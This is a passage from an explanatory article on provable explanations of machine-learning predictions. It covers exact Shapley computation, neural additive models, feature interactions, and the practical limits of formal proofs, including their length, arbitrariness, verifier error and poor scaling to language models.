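in the Shapley formula. After one split, for example, each half has a weight of 1/2. Multiplying each group's limits by its weight and adding them up gives a lower and an upper bound on the Shapley value.

The standard program that goes through every set of features is faster on small problems. On the German credit data, it took 9 seconds and the new method took 20. But the standard program ran out of memory above about a million sets. The new method found exact values for a dataset with 25 features, which has about 34 million sets, in just over five minutes. On sonar data with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound the values to within 10 percent of the output, but could not reach 1 percent in ten minutes. It found no useful bounds on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features.

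Calculating all the exact Shapley values for one digit image divided into 64 squares took only 34 seconds, because the network's output was constant across large groups of sets of squares. Exact calculation removes estimation error, but not the mismatch between Shapley values and sufficient reasons.

### Models built to be explained

Developers can also choose a model whose structure makes proofs easier. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) show how to find a smallest reason for such a model's prediction, which is infeasible for ordinary networks of any substantial size.

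Each feature affects the score independently, so a verifier can bound the worst loss each one could cause. Suppose the score is 5 points above the threshold, and four features could lower it by at most 4.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 points. Freeing the last three could lower the score by at most 4.5 points, which keeps it above the threshold, so fixing the first feature alone guarantees the prediction. If ordinary deletion frees the first feature before the others, it can free nothing else and returns a minimal reason with three features instead of one.

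On breast cancer data, the smallest reasons averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds each, while those found by ordinary deletion averaged more than 16 features and took over ten minutes. On home-loan data, the new method took 318 seconds compared with 146 for deletion, but its reasons had 5.6 features instead of 15.6.

In the same paper, Bassan and colleagues tested what happens without proof by replacing each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of a one-feature network, a very favourable setting for sampling. Sampling took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation, but the verifier could afterwards confirm only 31 percent of the explanations on the credit data and 25 percent on the home-loan data.

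Additive models can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only if income is low. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that allowing interactions among even a small fixed number of features makes smallest reasons as hard to find in the worst case as they are in ordinary networks. They offer two ways around this.

One approach is to limit which features interact, so they form small, separate groups. The method then treats each group as a single component and again finds a smallest reason. On German credit data, these reasons contained 31 percent of the features on average and took 3.6 minutes, while deletion in the default order kept 66 percent and took 51 minutes. The method found shorter reasons than deletion on all nine datasets in the study and was faster on seven.

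The other way is to require a stronger guarantee. Suppose two parts of a model share feature 2. When it is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the explanation can leave feature 2 out. The stronger guarantee has to hold even if the feature could take a different value in each part. The worst case is then −2 − 2 = −4, so the explanation has to include feature 2. An explanation that meets the stronger guarantee is still a sufficient reason, but it may contain more features than necessary.

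These models have to be in place before anyone asks for an explanation, so they don't help someone who has to explain a decision made by another kind of model.

### What a proof leaves open

The most common practical obstacle is access, because all these methods need the model's full structure and parameters.

Many exact explanations are also too long to read. A rule with nine conditions for a credit decision is manageable, but a list of 733 pixels hardly explains anything. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that for one of their digit images, the usual kind of reason covered too much of the picture to be informative. A smaller set, the pixels with known exceptions, showed a recognisable change from one digit to another.

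The choice among reasons remains arbitrary, and the order of testing affects an explanation's length as well as its content. De Palma and colleagues tried several orders on traffic signs with the same network and verifier. The average explanation had 852 pixels with one order and 287 with another. The longer explanations were just as valid, but a user who saw only one of them could not tell that a much shorter one existed.

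Restricting pixels to small changes weakens the guarantee, which readers can easily miss. If each pixel may change by at most 5 percent, the explanation covers only slight variations of one picture, not a different picture that shares the listed pixels. The researcher also chooses the limit, and if it is small enough, all the pixels can vary within it without changing the prediction, so the explanation lists no pixels. The restriction makes less sense for a loan application, where people want to know about changes larger than 5 percent.

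A proof is about the constraints, so it applies to the real model only if the model was translated into them correctly. The copy of the animal classifier that lacked its amphibian tree had a provable reason that was false of the original. Smaller differences, such as rounding, can matter when two scores are almost equal, but the pit viper's margin is at least 0.009, which is more than enough to absorb them. Bassan and colleagues add that verifiers for neural networks often work with numerical tolerances and time limits. An error in the solver could also produce a false proof, so it is valuable to have proofs that can be checked independently.

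Today's language models are far too large for these methods. The largest network in the FaVeX tests has about 17 million parameters, and explaining each image took more than an hour, while language models have billions of parameters. De Palma and colleagues tested only ReLU networks on images, and they expect that text may need substantial changes to the methods because words are discrete and can't be varied by small amounts the way pixel brightness can.

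### Do people use exact explanations better?

Bassan and colleagues state in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that sufficient and contrastive reasons have helped people predict models' outputs better than scores have. They cite, among other studies, the original Anchors experiment, where participants given rules were more accurate than LIME users on three of four tasks. But those rules were unproven, and many anchors fail an exact check. The experiment therefore supports giving people rules instead of scores, but doesn't test whether proven rules help more than unproven ones.

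Exactness could even make rules less useful by making them longer. A rule with nine conditions applies to far fewer cases than a rule with two and is harder to remember, but the shorter rule will sometimes make users confident in a wrong answer. To measure the value of proof, an experiment would have to give people proved and unproved rules in the same format, include cases where the unproved rules fail, and record both people's errors and the questions they leave unanswered.
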